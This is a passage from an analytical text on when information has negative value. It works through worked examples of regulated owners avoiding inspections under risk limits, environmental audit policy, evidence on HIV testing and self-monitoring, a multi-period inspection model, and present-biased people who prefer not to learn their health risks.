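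She also has to hide that she checked the sensor. If the regulator knew, it could take a missing report as an alarm and order the repair, which would put her back at −5.

### Fines and subsidies instead of a limit

The manager's best choice can differ from society's because she does not bear the neighbour's loss of 50. The regulator could remove this difference by fining her 50 for every failure. She would then choose to repair whenever the believed risk exceeded 0.4, so the rule would be redundant. Her cost function would again be the lower envelope of straight lines, so no free signal could hurt her. At a believed risk of 0.3, the weak signal would be worth 7.5 to her, the same as its value to society.

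Alternatively, the regulator could pay 20 towards each repair. She would then pay 40 and again repair when she believed the risk was above 0.4. The weak signal would be worth 5 to her, because both of her possible costs would be two-thirds of society's. She would never avoid the signal, but she would refuse to buy it for 6, even though society would gain if she bought it. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the regulator pay her for collecting information. Here the payment would be 2.5, the difference between the signal's value to society and its value to her.

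A regulator can also use fines for failures to pay for repair subsidies. Pozzi and colleagues give an example in which a failure costs society ten times as much as a repair, 35% of assets need a repair under society's limit, and the rest have an average failure probability of 4%. A fine of about four times the repair cost for each failure then pays for a 30% subsidy on each repair.

To set these amounts, the regulator has to know the owners' costs and how their beliefs are distributed. Any additional payments for collecting information change the incentives that these amounts create. An owner whose building has just collapsed may also be unable to pay four times the repair cost, and one who expects to go bankrupt first will give little weight to the fine. To avoid this problem, Pozzi and colleagues propose charging for the risk in advance, in proportion to the probability of failure. The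 manager would pay $50p$ for leaving the pump alone at belief $p$. Because the charge rises in a straight line with her belief, with no jump, it does not make the value of information negative. The regulator still needs to know $p$.

A regulator can make the inspection compulsory, as Florida does for condominium buildings. According to the City of Cape Coral's *Condominium Inspections FAQ*, an owners' association must start repairing substantial structural deterioration within 365 days of receiving the report of a second-phase inspection. On its own, that deadline would give associations a reason never to commission a report, but the inspection programme is mandatory. Pozzi and colleagues consider a stricter code that would set a formula for the value of information and force owners to buy any signal that costs less than that value. They expect this to be controversial.

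### Negligence and recklessness

The law can also discourage people from looking for a danger, without requiring any repairs, by punishing them more heavily if they knew about it. Recklessness, which is knowingly exposing others to a risk, typically carries a heavier penalty than negligence, which is failing to take the care expected of a prudent person. Pozzi and colleagues point out that an agent may therefore avoid information in order to be only negligent, rather than reckless, if something goes wrong. They cite an environmental clean-up, described by the social scientist Steve Rayner, whose managers took few field samples to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success.

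Suppose the regulator drops the repair rule and fines the manager 50 only if the pump fails after she has learned that the probability of damage is above 0.4. If she never checks, she expects to pay 30. If she checks the weak sensor and it raises an alarm, doing nothing would have an expected cost of 0.5 × 150 = 75, so she repairs for 60. Her position is the same as under the legal limit.

| Regulation | Expected cost without looking | Expected cost with the weak signal | Value of the weak signal at 0.3 |
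|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Compulsory repair above 0.4 | 30 | 35 | −5 |
| Fine of 50 for every failure | 45 | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| Subsidy of 20 for every repair | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Fine of 50 only if she knew | 30 | 35 | −5 |

She therefore values the sensor if the fine of 50 applies to every failure, but avoids it if the fine applies only to failures she was warned about. If the fine for those failures were only 10, she would not even make the repair after an alarm. Her expected cost would then be 55, and the sensor would be worth −2.5 to her. Courts can remove the incentive to avoid the sensor by penalising the failure to look. If she had to pay the 50 after any failure that followed a decision not to check, her expected cost without checking would be 45, and she would gain 10 by checking.

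### Environmental audits

These incentives have arisen under environmental law for decades, because large firms often cannot tell whether they comply without a costly search. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. The state then used the company's disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines for violations it would otherwise never have known about.

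In their model, an audit raises the chance that the regulator finds a leak. Suppose that a leak does 100 of harm and costs 60 to fix, and that the firm cannot fix it without an audit. The regulator catches half of the leaks at audited firms and a quarter at unaudited firms. It sets the fine at 200, so an audited firm that leaves a leak unfixed expects to pay 100, the full harm. The audited firm therefore prefers to fix the leak for 60. But an unaudited firm expects to pay only 50, so even a free audit is worth −10 to the firm, while society would gain 40 from it.

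If the leak cost 120 to fix, it would not be worth fixing, but an audit would still double the firm's expected fine from 50 to 100. A negligence standard, which spares firms whose leaks are not worth fixing, would remove that loss but leave the −10 on leaks that are worth fixing. Pfaff and Sanchirico's benchmark solution is to charge unaudited firms a higher fine, in this case 400, so that they also expect to pay 100. They concede that regulators can seldom see how hard a firm has looked for violations, and they suggest using substitutes for that information, such as how the regulator detected the violation.

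The US Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 Audit Policy lowers penalties for firms that voluntarily look for violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. If a systematic audit found the violation, the policy waives the punitive part of the fine, but the firm still pays the part that recovers what it gained by breaking the rule. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations that firms disclosed under this policy between 1994 and 1999 with those that the agency found by its usual methods. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but only 17.0% of the others. The agency's proposed fines, before any reduction, were also smaller for the disclosed violations. *Corporate self policing and the environment* compared 551 firms that used the policy with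 551 violators that did not, and likewise found that firms used it more for failures to report than for emissions violations. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement led more firms to use the policy. These results fit the theory that firms avoid looking for expensive problems, but they would look the same if firms searched thoroughly and did not disclose the serious findings.

By 2000, 21 states had instead passed laws that in some form kept firms' audit findings out of evidence, and some also granted immunity for harms that a firm discovered and corrected. The EPA objected to these "secrecy and amnesty" laws and threatened to withdraw regulatory authority from states that adopted them.

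### Monitors, water samples and medical tests

Public bodies have similar incentives when their own measurements can put them in breach. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) studied an air monitor in Jersey City that was suspected of having been deliberately shut down during a traffic jam in 2013. It took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the United States, they found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. The missing data do not show anyone's motive, but ordinary breakdowns would not be expected to follow the pollution forecast this way.

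Drinking water tests are an example of overvalued information. Under the US Total Coliform Rule, which limits bacteria in piped water, a large system was in violation if more than 5% of its samples in a month tested positive. A system with 3 positive samples out of 40 was over the limit, but 20 more clean samples would bring it down to exactly 5%. *Sampling out*, a study of more than 500 Massachusetts water systems from 1993 to 2003, found that the systems with the most to gain from extra samples were the most likely to take them. Without this practice, there would have been a significant number of additional violations. The rule is based on sample counts and not directly on a belief, but it creates the same incentive to buy data that may lift a constraint.

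The evidence on HIV testing is more mixed. In June 2006, Mali passed a law that requires people with HIV to tell their sexual partners within six weeks of diagnosis or face prison or a fine. The duty applies only to people who know their status, which gives people a reason not to find out. Kudo (2022), in *Impact of Legislation for Infectious Disease Control*, found that the share of women who accepted an HIV test in a national health survey fell by 2–4% on the day the law passed. But the survey did not give participants their results, so refusing the test did not help them avoid learning their status. Kudo attributes the fall to stigma, fear of punishment or both, and stigma may account for much of it.

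In the United States, *Criminal law and HIV testing* found that people at high risk were no less likely to report a recent test in states with HIV-specific criminal laws. But they reported fewer tests where newspapers covered such laws more often, perhaps because people must know about a law to be deterred by it. *Nondisclosure prosecutions and population health outcomes* found no statistically significant relationship between prosecutions and HIV prevention efforts in Ottawa, although some people with HIV told interviewers that they had become less willing to talk to health workers.

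In Toronto, researchers told men who have sex with men about prosecutions in Ontario and asked whether fear of prosecution would affect their decision to get tested for HIV. About 7% of the HIV-negative men said it would make them less likely to get tested (Center for HIV Law and Policy, 2018). The researchers calculated that a 7% fall in testing could raise the potential for transmission by 18.5%. *Prosecution of non-disclosure of HIV status*, the study itself, explains that this small fall matters because most men in Canada who know they have HIV receive treatment that suppresses the virus, while those who don't know go untreated. The 7% figure is based on stated intentions rather than measured changes in behaviour.

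Airline pilots can lose the medical certificate they need to fly if they report certain symptoms. In *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, a survey of 1,220 pilots, 28.3% did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate, and 54.0% would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed no effect on their careers. These pilots were hiding symptoms they already knew about, but there are also signs that pilots avoid finding out about their health. *Alcohol, Cancer, Neurobiology, and Aviation Safety*, a review of research on pilots' health, cites surveys in which American military aviators often admitted avoiding medical care for fear of losing their flying status.

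## Repeated inspection and repair under such a rule

The owner of a pump or a bridge decides many times whether to repair it, and a reading taken this year affects what the rule will require in later years. The owner may also need to decide whether to accept a permanent monitoring system, which is a bigger commitment than checking one sensor. Li and Pozzi extend the analysis to an owner who faces a limit on believed risk in every period.

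### The model, period by period

Their model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in which the same events happen in every period:

1. The asset is in some state $x$ (intact, damaged or failed), and the owner has a belief $b$ about which.
2. She may receive an additional signal $y$, such as a sensor reading, which changes her belief to $b_y$.
3. She takes an action $a$, which is either to repair the asset or to do nothing, and expects to pay $c(b,a)$ in that period.
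4. The state changes from $x$ to $x'$ with probability $P(x' \mid x,a)$.
5. She makes a routine observation $z$, which she gets with or without a sensor. In the example below, it tells her only whether the asset has failed.

Her belief at the start of the next period is

$$b'_z(x') = \frac{P(z \mid x')\sum_x P(x' \mid x,a)\,b(x)}{P(z \mid b,a)}.$$

The sum updates the old belief for one period of wear, and the rest of the formula applies Bayes' rule to the routine observation. In Li and Pozzi's example, an intact asset becomes damaged with probability 0.04 in each period, and a damaged one fails with probability 0.12. If the owner of a new asset sees only that it is still working, the probability she assigns to damage rises from 0 to 4%, then 7.4%, then 10.3% over the first three periods.

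Costs that come later count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.95, a cost of 1 in the next period counts as 0.95 today. The expected total cost of following a policy $\pi$ without any additional signals then satisfies a Bellman equation, which splits the total into this period's cost and the discounted cost of everything after it:

$$V_\pi(b) = c\big(b,\pi(b)\big) + \gamma \sum_z P\big(z \mid b,\pi(b)\big)\,V_\pi(b'_z).$$

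An owner free to choose would take the action that minimises the right-hand side at each belief. Under a limit on believed risk, the policy is fixed in advance, and the equation only adds up its cost. This sum is hard to compute because the owner can pass through an endless series of different beliefs. Li and Pozzi therefore represent the policy by a finite-state controller, a machine with a limited number of memory states, each with its own action.

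### One signal or a permanent flow

The value of a reading today depends on whether more readings will follow. Let $W_\pi(b)$ be the expected total cost of acting now at belief $b$ if an additional signal arrives in every later period. Li and Pozzi define three values.

The *pessimistic* value is the value of a signal now if no others will follow:

$$v_{\text{pess}}(b) = V_\pi(b) - \sum_y P(y \mid b)\,V_\pi(b_y).$$

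The *optimistic* value is the value of a signal now if signals will arrive in every later period whether or not the owner takes this one:

$$v_{\text{opt}}(b) = W_\pi(b) - \sum_y P(y \mid b)\,W_\pi(b_y).$$

The *flow* value compares a signal in every period, starting now, with no signals at all:

$$v_{\text{flow}}(b) = V_\pi(b) - \sum_y P(y \mid b)\,W_\pi(b_y).$$

The names describe what the owner assumes about future access to information. They do not imply that the optimistic value is the higher one.

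A recursion links these values. At the same belief, the policy takes the same action, so $V_\pi$ and $W_\pi$ include the same cost for this period. They differ only from the next period on, when one owner has the flow of signals and the other doesn't. The difference $V_\pi(b) - W_\pi(b)$ is therefore the discounted expected value of the flow one period later, which gives

$$v_{\text{flow}}(b) = v_{\text{opt}}(b) + \gamma\sum_z P\big(z \mid b,\pi(b)\big)\,v_{\text{flow}}(b'_z).$$

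The flow is worth the optimistic value of today's signal plus the discounted value of the flow from the next period. If the optimistic value were the same number $v$ in every period, the flow would be worth $v/(1-\gamma)$, or $20v$ at a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$. A small loss on each reading can therefore add up to a large loss on a monitoring system.

We can also start from the pessimistic value:

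$$v_{\text{flow}}(b) = v_{\text{pess}}(b) + \gamma\sum_y P(y \mid b)\sum_z P\big(z \mid b_y,\pi(b_y)\big)\,v_{\text{flow}}(b'_{y,z}).$$

This version uses the beliefs of an owner who looks at each signal, whereas the first uses those of an owner who does not.

### Why a free owner never loses

If the owner follows the best policy, none of the three values can be negative, for the same reasons as in Good's theorem. A plan for many periods sets an action for every possible history of observations, and its expected cost is linear in the starting belief. The best policy's expected cost is therefore concave in that belief, with or without later signals, so the pessimistic and optimistic values cannot be negative. The flow value cannot be negative because the owner can ignore the monitor.

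This argument fails under a limit on believed risk. Two owners who have seen the same readings but started from different beliefs may have to act differently, so the rule is not a plan of this kind, and its cost is not a straight-line function of the starting belief.

In *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments*, Andriotis, Papakonstantinou and Chatzi (2019) proved that occasional inspections and permanent monitoring of deteriorating structures never have a negative value under the optimal policy. They add that this need not hold for the locally optimal policies that engineers typically use, so an owner without a regulator could also lose by monitoring if she followed a poor rule of thumb.

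Even for a free owner, the gain from inspecting is much larger at some beliefs than at others. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) presents a planning algorithm that saves computing time by ignoring observations wherever they would improve the result by less than a chosen percentage, and proves a bound on how much worse this can make the result.

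### Li and Pozzi's numerical example

Costs in the example are multiples of the owner's loss from a failure. A repair costs the owner 0.5. For society, a repair costs about a quarter as much as a failure, so if it also costs society 0.5, society loses about 2 from each failure. The regulator requires a repair when the probability of damage exceeds 35%, whereas the owner would wait until it exceeded 60%.

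An owner without a sensor never reaches either threshold if she starts with a new asset. Suppose that 100 of 300 working assets are damaged. In the next period, 12 of these fail and 88 remain damaged, while 8 of the 200 intact assets become damaged. That leaves 96 damaged assets among 288 survivors, which is again one third. The probability of damage in a working asset therefore climbs towards 1/3 and stops, because an asset that has survived for a long time is less likely to have been damaged for long. (Li and Pozzi's table of probabilities appears to swap the chances that a damaged asset fails and that it survives, but they state the same ceiling of 1/3, which fits only a failure probability of 0.12.)

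The 35% limit is just above that ceiling, so the rule never forces a repair on an owner who makes only the routine observations. After a few years, however, almost any bad news will trigger a repair.

We can recover both thresholds by assuming that a repair makes the asset intact at once, and that after a failure the owner bears the loss of 1 and also pays 0.5 to restore it. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be the owner's expected total costs when the asset is intact, damaged and failed, if she repairs it only after a failure. Then

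$$A = 0.95(0.96A + 0.04B),\qquad B = 0.95(0.88B + 0.12C),\qquad C = 1.5 + A,$$

which gives $A \approx 0.643$, $B \approx 1.490$ and $C \approx 2.143$. At a probability of damage $p$, doing nothing has an expected cost of $0.643 + 0.847p$, and repairing costs $0.5 + 0.643 = 1.143$. The two are equal at $p = 0.59$. With a loss of 2 from each failure, the same calculation gives society a threshold of 0.354.

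On these assumptions, the owner's expected cost jumps from 0.94 to 1.14 as her belief crosses the limit. If her belief is just below the limit, an almost uninformative signal could therefore raise her expected cost by half of that jump, about 0.10, as it did for the manager of the pump.

Li and Pozzi get a similar result for their own sensor. Just below the limit, the pessimistic value is about −0.08, so the owner would pay about 8% of the cost of a failure to avoid a single reading. (One passage prints this figure without the minus sign.) The optimistic value averages −0.008. The value of a permanent flow is −0.16, which matches the recursion for a loss of 0.008 in every period (−0.008/(1 − 0.95)). The owner would pay almost a third of the price of a repair to keep the monitoring system off her asset permanently.

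### A monitor with false alarms

A simpler sensor shows how such a loss builds up. Suppose it raises an alarm on every damaged asset and on 5% of intact ones. Of 1,000 assets that were intact one period ago, 40 are now damaged and 960 are still intact, so the sensor raises 40 true alarms and 48 false ones. An alarm raises the probability of damage from 4% to 45%, and silence lowers it to zero. Because the limit is 35%, the owner must repair after every alarm.

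She then knows after each signal that the asset is intact, either because the sensor was silent or because she has just repaired it. Her belief before the next signal is always 4%. In each period she has an 8.8% chance of paying for a repair, so she pays 0.044 per period on average. For an owner with a new asset, these payments start in the next period and have a total discounted cost of 0.95 × 0.044/0.05 = 0.836. Without the monitor, she would expect to pay 0.643. The asset never fails while she has the monitor, but having it still costs her 0.193 more, because more than half of the repairs are unnecessary.

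If she got only this one signal, its pessimistic value at a belief of 4% would be about −0.010. The chance of an alarm is 8.8%, and an alarm would force her to pay 1.143 when doing nothing would cost 1.028. Her belief is back at 4% before every signal, so the second recursion gives a flow value of −0.010/0.05, or about −0.20, from the moment the first signal is due.

An owner not bound by the limit would instead wait a period after one alarm and repair only if the sensor raised another. If there is a second alarm, the asset is damaged with probability 94%; if there is none, the first alarm was false. Waiting carries a 5.5% chance that the asset fails in the meantime, but it avoids most of the unnecessary repairs.

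| Monitoring and repair of a new asset | Owner's expected cost | Society's expected cost | Value of monitoring to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, repair only after a failure | 0.643 | 1.072 | – |
| Signal every period, repair at the first alarm | 0.836 | 0.836 | −0.193 |
| Signal every period, repair at the second alarm in a row | 0.448 | 0.528 | 0.195 |

The same monitor is worth 0.195 to the unregulated owner and −0.193 to the regulated one. Society also does better when the owner waits for a second alarm. The 35% limit was right for an asset without a monitor, where waiting could reveal nothing except a failure. It is too strict, even from society's point of view, when another reading is due in the next period.

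### Limits that depend on monitoring

Li and Pozzi therefore distinguish a fixed rule, which keeps the same limit whatever information the owner has, from a flexible rule, which relaxes the limit when monitoring is available. In their example, relaxed limits of 44% and 52% reduce the owner's reasons to avoid information.

The benefit of relaxing the limit depends on the probability of damage that the owner infers from the readings. For the sensor with false alarms, a limit of 44% changes nothing, because one alarm raises that probability to 45%. A limit of 52% lets the owner wait for a second alarm, which raises the monitor's value from −0.193 to 0.195.

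A flexible rule can also lead an owner to overvalue information. Suppose the probability of damage is 40%. An owner without a monitor must repair the asset, at an expected total cost of 1.143. If merely installing a monitor raised her limit to 52%, she could do nothing instead, at an expected cost of about 0.982. She would pay up to 0.16 for a monitor that provided no information. To prevent this, the regulator would have to make the limit depend on the quality of the monitoring.

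### Noise, the limit and the speed of deterioration

A less accurate sensor is not always worse for the regulated owner. A perfect monitor is worth 0.263 to the owner of a new asset, even under the fixed limit of 35%, because she repairs only real damage. If the sensor never misses damage but raises false alarms, each percentage point in the false alarm rate lowers that value by about 0.09, so it reaches zero at 2.9% and about −0.44 at 7.7%. Beyond 7.7%, a single alarm on a recently repaired asset is too weak to raise the estimated probability of damage above 35%, so the owner no longer has to act on it immediately.

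A stricter limit can make an owner overvalue a monitor that she would otherwise pay to avoid. If the regulator lowered the limit from 35% to 18%, an owner without a monitor would reach it after seven periods without a failure, and would have to repair the asset each time. Her expected cost would rise from 0.643 to 1.389. With the sensor that raises 5% false alarms, her cost would stay at 0.836, so the sensor would be worth 0.553 to her. That is more than the price of a repair and almost three times the sensor's value to a free owner.

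This may explain why a study of a bridge found no avoidance of information under a strict limit. *A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring* (2022) simulates a deteriorating two-span bridge whose operator can add continuous vibration sensors to ordinary inspections. Based on cost alone, the best threshold for repairs was a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. When the authorities instead imposed a limit of 1 in 100,000, the sensors were still worth about €77,000, only slightly less than under the cost-based threshold. An operator under such a strict limit would probably have to make repairs with or without the sensors.

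Li and Pozzi's remarks about deterioration are hard to reconcile. They report that faster deterioration shrinks the pessimistic value but strengthens avoidance. These remarks agree only if "shrinks" means that the value becomes more negative, since a value closer to zero should weaken avoidance. Li and Pozzi also place the effect on the right side of the limit, although avoidance occurs on the left, where the rule does not yet apply.

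Under the cost assumptions that reproduce their thresholds, faster deterioration can strengthen or weaken avoidance, depending on what speeds up. If the limit stays at 35% and damaged assets fail twice as fast, with probability 0.24 instead of 0.12, the jump in the owner's cost falls from 0.204 to 0.121. Damage is then more dangerous to her too, so she would choose to repair above 46% and objects less to the rule. But if intact assets become damaged twice as fast, with probability 0.04 instead of 0.02, the jump grows from 0.173 to 0.204. A repair is worth less to her when the repaired asset will soon be damaged again, so she objects more to a forced repair.

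### What the model leaves out

The three values cover a signal now with none to follow and a signal in every later period, but an owner may be able to choose when to look. Suppose the owner with the 5% false alarm rate checks the sensor only when three periods have passed since she last knew the asset was intact. By then, the probability of damage is 10.3%, and an alarm raises it to 70%, which is above her own threshold as well as the regulator's. Her expected cost is 0.564, so the sensor is worth 0.079 to her, whereas checking it every period would raise her expected cost by 0.193. Society's expected cost is also lower, at 0.648 instead of 0.836. As long as the regulator doesn't object to her leaving the sensor off, the option to use it cannot hurt her.

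Delay can also make information look harmful when no rule is involved. Shaiderman and Solan (2026), in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, study someone who must guess the state of a changing system on a future date, such as a naval unit that searches one sector a day for a moving submarine. If the system starts in its long-run balance, observing for longer never lowers the chance of a correct guess. From other starting points it can, as in a two-state example where the chance starts at 2/3 and falls with every period added. This happens because observing for longer also postpones the guess, which gives the state more time to change. If the date of the guess stayed the same, an extra observation could not hurt, so this is not a negative value of information in the sense used here.

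Li and Pozzi do not extend the fines and subsidies of the earlier paper by Pozzi and colleagues to many periods. In the example with false alarms, a fine of 1 for every failure would make the owner's costs equal to society's. Her expected cost without a monitor would rise to 1.072, so she would gain 0.236 by installing one, even if the limit stayed at 35%. She would gain 0.544 if she could also wait for a second alarm. The fine would therefore stop her from avoiding the monitor, but she would still lose more than half of the monitor's potential benefit because of the fixed limit.

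The example also has only one decision maker, and she knows the rates of damage and failure exactly. In practice, the person who pays for monitoring is often not the one who acts on it. *Quantifying the benefit of structural health monitoring* shows that the value of a monitoring system can be negative when a structure's owner and manager are different people, even if both are rational.

Later work by Pozzi and others has focused on systems with several owners. *Multi-agent Value of Information for components' inspections* (Lin, Balcan and colleagues, 2023) analyses owners who each maintain one component, share all inspection results and decide only once. *Subsidy design for better social outcomes* looks for the smallest subsidy that prevents owners in such systems from avoiding inspections. Finding it exactly is computationally hard in general, but a planner can learn a good subsidy from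 data on a moderate number of similar systems. The repeated games in that paper are a series of separate systems, such as infrastructure projects in different counties, so they do not show how an owner's attitude to information changes as a single asset ages.

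## A future self with weaker self-control

The manager avoided the weak sensor because a regulator would have made her act on its alarm. A person's own later preferences can do the same. The best-studied cause is *present bias*, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In the usual model, a person at time $t$ ranks the possible futures by

$$U_t = u_t + \beta\,(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \dots),$$

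where $u_t$ is the pleasure or pain in period $t$. The factor $\delta$ is an ordinary discount factor, like $\gamma$ in the model of repeated inspection. The bias factor $\beta$, which is below one, multiplies every future payoff equally, however near or distant it is.

The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Internal Conflict & Hyperbolic Discounting* describe someone who prefers $99 today to $100 tomorrow, but prefers $100 next Tuesday to $99 next Monday. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$, every future payoff counts at half its value. Tomorrow's $100 is therefore worth $50 today, and the person takes the $99. Next week's payoffs are worth $49.50 and $50, so the person plans to wait for Tuesday. On Monday, however, the choice is between $99 and $50, and the person takes the $99. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. Ordinary discounting cannot cause it, because it shrinks Tuesday's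 payoff relative to Monday's by the same proportion no matter when the person chooses.

Not everyone who favours the present changes their mind like this. Ericson and Laibson use "present-focused preferences" for a wider class that includes present bias, and point out that preferences in this class need not be dynamically inconsistent.

### A test that is better not taken

Anna has a bias factor of 0.5. Tomorrow she will have the chance to drink heavily, which would give her an immediate benefit of 5 and harm her later. The harm is equally likely to be 6 or 18, depending on her constitution, and she could find out which by taking a free test today.

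Today, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so Anna halves both and the bias does not affect how they compare. Even the smaller harm exceeds 5, so she wants to abstain tomorrow whatever the test shows. Tomorrow, she will count the pleasure in full and halve only the harm.

Without the test, tomorrow's Anna expects a harm of 12, which she counts as 6, so she abstains. If the test shows that the harm is 18, she counts it as 9 and still abstains. But if it shows that the harm is 6, she counts it as 3 and drinks, which today's Anna values at 5 − 6 = −1. The test is therefore worth ½ × (−1) = −0.5 to today's Anna, or −0.25 after she applies her own bias factor. Below, all values that today's Anna gives to tomorrow's events leave out that factor. She can't resolve today to ignore the result, because tomorrow's Anna would have to ignore it.

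Let $p$ be the probability that the harm is 18. The expected harm is $6 + 12p$, and tomorrow's Anna drinks if half of that is below 5, which happens when $p$ is below 1/3. Today's Anna has an expected loss of $1 + 12p$ when $p$ is below 1/3 and 0 when it is above. As $p$ rises, the loss climbs to 5 at $p = 1/3$ and then drops to zero.

Like the jump at the regulator's limit, this drop makes some information harmful and other information too attractive. Suppose that $p$ is 0.3, so that Anna will drink tomorrow, at an expected cost of 4.6. A signal that moves her belief to 0.2 or 0.4 with equal chance lowers the expected cost to ½ × 3.4 = 1.7, because at 0.4 she would be frightened out of drinking. The signal is worth 2.9 to today's Anna, although no result could change what she wants to do.

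Anna avoids the test only if she foresees what she will do. Economists call such people sophisticated, and those who expect to keep to today's plan naive. A naive Anna thinks the test is worth 0, sees no harm in taking it, and loses 0.5 on average. A sophisticated Anna is in effect deciding what to tell another person, her future self. *Dynamic (In)Consistency and the Value of Information* (Jakobsen, 2017) analyses the general problem in which one person ranks sources of information that another will use.

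### Many selves in a row

Anna may have the same choice every day. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study a person who repeatedly decides whether to consume something that affects future welfare to an unknown extent. The person can learn more through free sampling but cannot commit to future consumption or learning. Carrillo and Mariotti treat the person at each date as a separate player and look for a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, in which each self's choice depends only on the current situation, including its belief, and is a best response to what the later selves will do. In some equilibria, learning stops early because at certain beliefs every self declines another free sample.

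Suppose that Anna can take the test each morning and then decide whether to drink that day. Let $\delta$ be 0.9, and let the harm from one day's drinking be either 6 or 18, valued on that day before she applies the bias factor. If a test shows that the harm is 6, she will drink that day and every day after. She gains 5 − 3 = 2 from drinking today. Each later day's drinking is a loss of 1, and these losses, discounted to today, add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, which she halves to 4.5. Her total is −2.5. If the test shows that the harm is 18, she never drinks and the total is 0. Testing today is therefore worth −1.25 on average.

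Not testing today is worth 0 to today's Anna if her later selves will not test either. If tomorrow's Anna will test anyway, not testing today leaves today's Anna with an even chance of suffering the loss of 4.5 without having had any of the pleasure.

| Today's choice | If no later self will test | If tomorrow's self will test |
|---|---|---|
| Test | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Do not test | 0 | −2.25 |

So there are two equilibria. If each self expects the next one not to look, nobody looks and each gets 0. If each self expects the next one to look, today's self looks too and gets −1.25. Every self is better off in the equilibrium where nobody looks. Carrillo and Mariotti similarly prove that, in their model, every equilibrium with strategic ignorance is better for all the selves than complete learning, whatever the current belief.

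Each self would most like to be the only one who knows and the only one who drinks, but it cannot keep the result from its successors. The selves also stay ignorant only if they care enough about a long future. If $\delta$ were below 0.8, today's Anna would test even if no other self ever did. If every self knew which day was the last, that day's self would test, because it would have no successors. The self before it, expecting this, would test too, and so on back to the first day.

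### Acting early to avoid learning

A person who cannot stop information from arriving may act before it does. In *The value of information when preferences are dynamically inconsistent*, Brocas and Carrillo (2000) find that people may knowingly make an irreversible investment at a loss to keep themselves from misusing information that arrives later.

Suppose a developer with a bias factor of 0.5, who gives future costs and benefits half the weight of immediate ones, can build only today or tomorrow. The project brings an immediate expected benefit of 4.8 and a later cost of 10. Building today is worth 4.8 − 5 = −0.2 to her, so she would rather never build. Without news, tomorrow's self would reach the same conclusion. But a minor report due in the morning will raise the expected benefit to 5.2 or lower it to 4.4, with equal chance. If it rises to 5.2, tomorrow's self will build, because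 the cost counts as only 5. Today's self values that outcome at ½ × (5.2 − 10) = −2.4 and gives it a one-half chance, so waiting is worth −1.2. She therefore builds today, accepting a loss of 0.2 to avoid the larger expected loss from waiting.

A more informative report would remove the problem. If the report would reveal whether the benefit is 12, which has probability 0.4, or 0, tomorrow's self would build only when the benefit exceeds the full cost. Waiting would then be worth 0.4 × ½ × (12 − 10) = 0.4, so the developer would wait. Brocas and Carrillo, in *A Theory of Haste with Applications to Construction of Nuclear Power Plants*, conclude more generally that the value of waiting for information is positive if enough information will arrive in the meantime and negative if only a little will.

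Their review also covers activities that people learn about by doing them. Someone may then abstain completely even though moderate consumption would be better if it were possible. In Anna's case, if a first drink showed that the harm was only 6, she would end up drinking every day.

Health test results can also weaken a person's self-control. In *Breakdown of Will and the Value of Information*, Kuehn and Wambach define will as the strategies people use against their own inconsistency. In their model, news of a serious illness can make these strategies fail, so a free and confidential genetic test can have negative value.

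### Commitment and partial warnings

If Anna could bind herself today not to drink tomorrow, the test could no longer hurt her. In the example with harms of 6 and 18, its value would rise from −0.5 to 0. Today's Anna wants to abstain in both cases, so the result would not change her choice and the test's value would not become positive.

The test can have a positive value only if one of the possible harms is below 5. Suppose the harm is equally likely to be 3, 9 or 24. Without the test, tomorrow's Anna expects a harm of 12 and abstains. If she learns it is 3, she drinks, and today's Anna gains 2. If she learns it is 9, she counts it as 4.5 and drinks, and today's Anna loses 4. If she learns it is 24, she abstains. The test is therefore worth (2 − 4)/3 = −2/3 to today's Anna.

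Now suppose Anna can leave her money with a friend, who will see the result and return the money only if the harm is 3. The test is then worth 2/3, because Anna gets the gain of 2 without the loss of 4. A naive Anna would value the test at 2/3 even without the friend, and she would be wrong. Banning herself from drinking altogether would not be enough, because it would also rule out the one case in which drinking is worthwhile.

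A doctor could achieve the same outcome without holding any money by telling Anna only whether the harm is 3. If it is not, she believes that it is equally likely to be 9 or 24. She counts the average harm of 16.5 as 8.25, so she abstains. This partial information is worth 2/3 to today's Anna, while the full result is worth −2/3.

Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues (2022), in *Information Nudges and Self-Control*, develop this idea into a theory of health warnings. In one of their examples, a person can indulge today and tomorrow. Each indulgence gives 1 at once and, with probability $\theta$, a harm of 3 two periods later. The bias factor is 0.5 and there is no other discounting. The person indulges on both days if the believed risk is below 2/3. Judged today, however, indulging on both days is worth

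$$1 + 0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 \times 3\theta = 1.5 - 3\theta,$$

which is negative when $\theta$ exceeds 1/2. Someone who believes the risk to be between 1/2 and 2/3 would therefore rather abstain on both days than indulge on both, but indulges anyway. Such a person would like best of all to indulge today and abstain tomorrow, but tomorrow's self won't cooperate.

Suppose that risks are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1 across a population. People who know only this believe their risk is 0.7, so they abstain and get 0. If everyone learns their exact risk, those below 2/3 indulge, and the population's average payoff is about −0.044. If people learn only whether their risk is above 1/2, those who get the warning believe their risk is 0.75 and abstain. Only the people who gain by indulging do so, and the average payoff is 0.025. Mariotti and colleagues prove that a single cutoff of this kind is always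 among the best warnings when everyone has the same bias.

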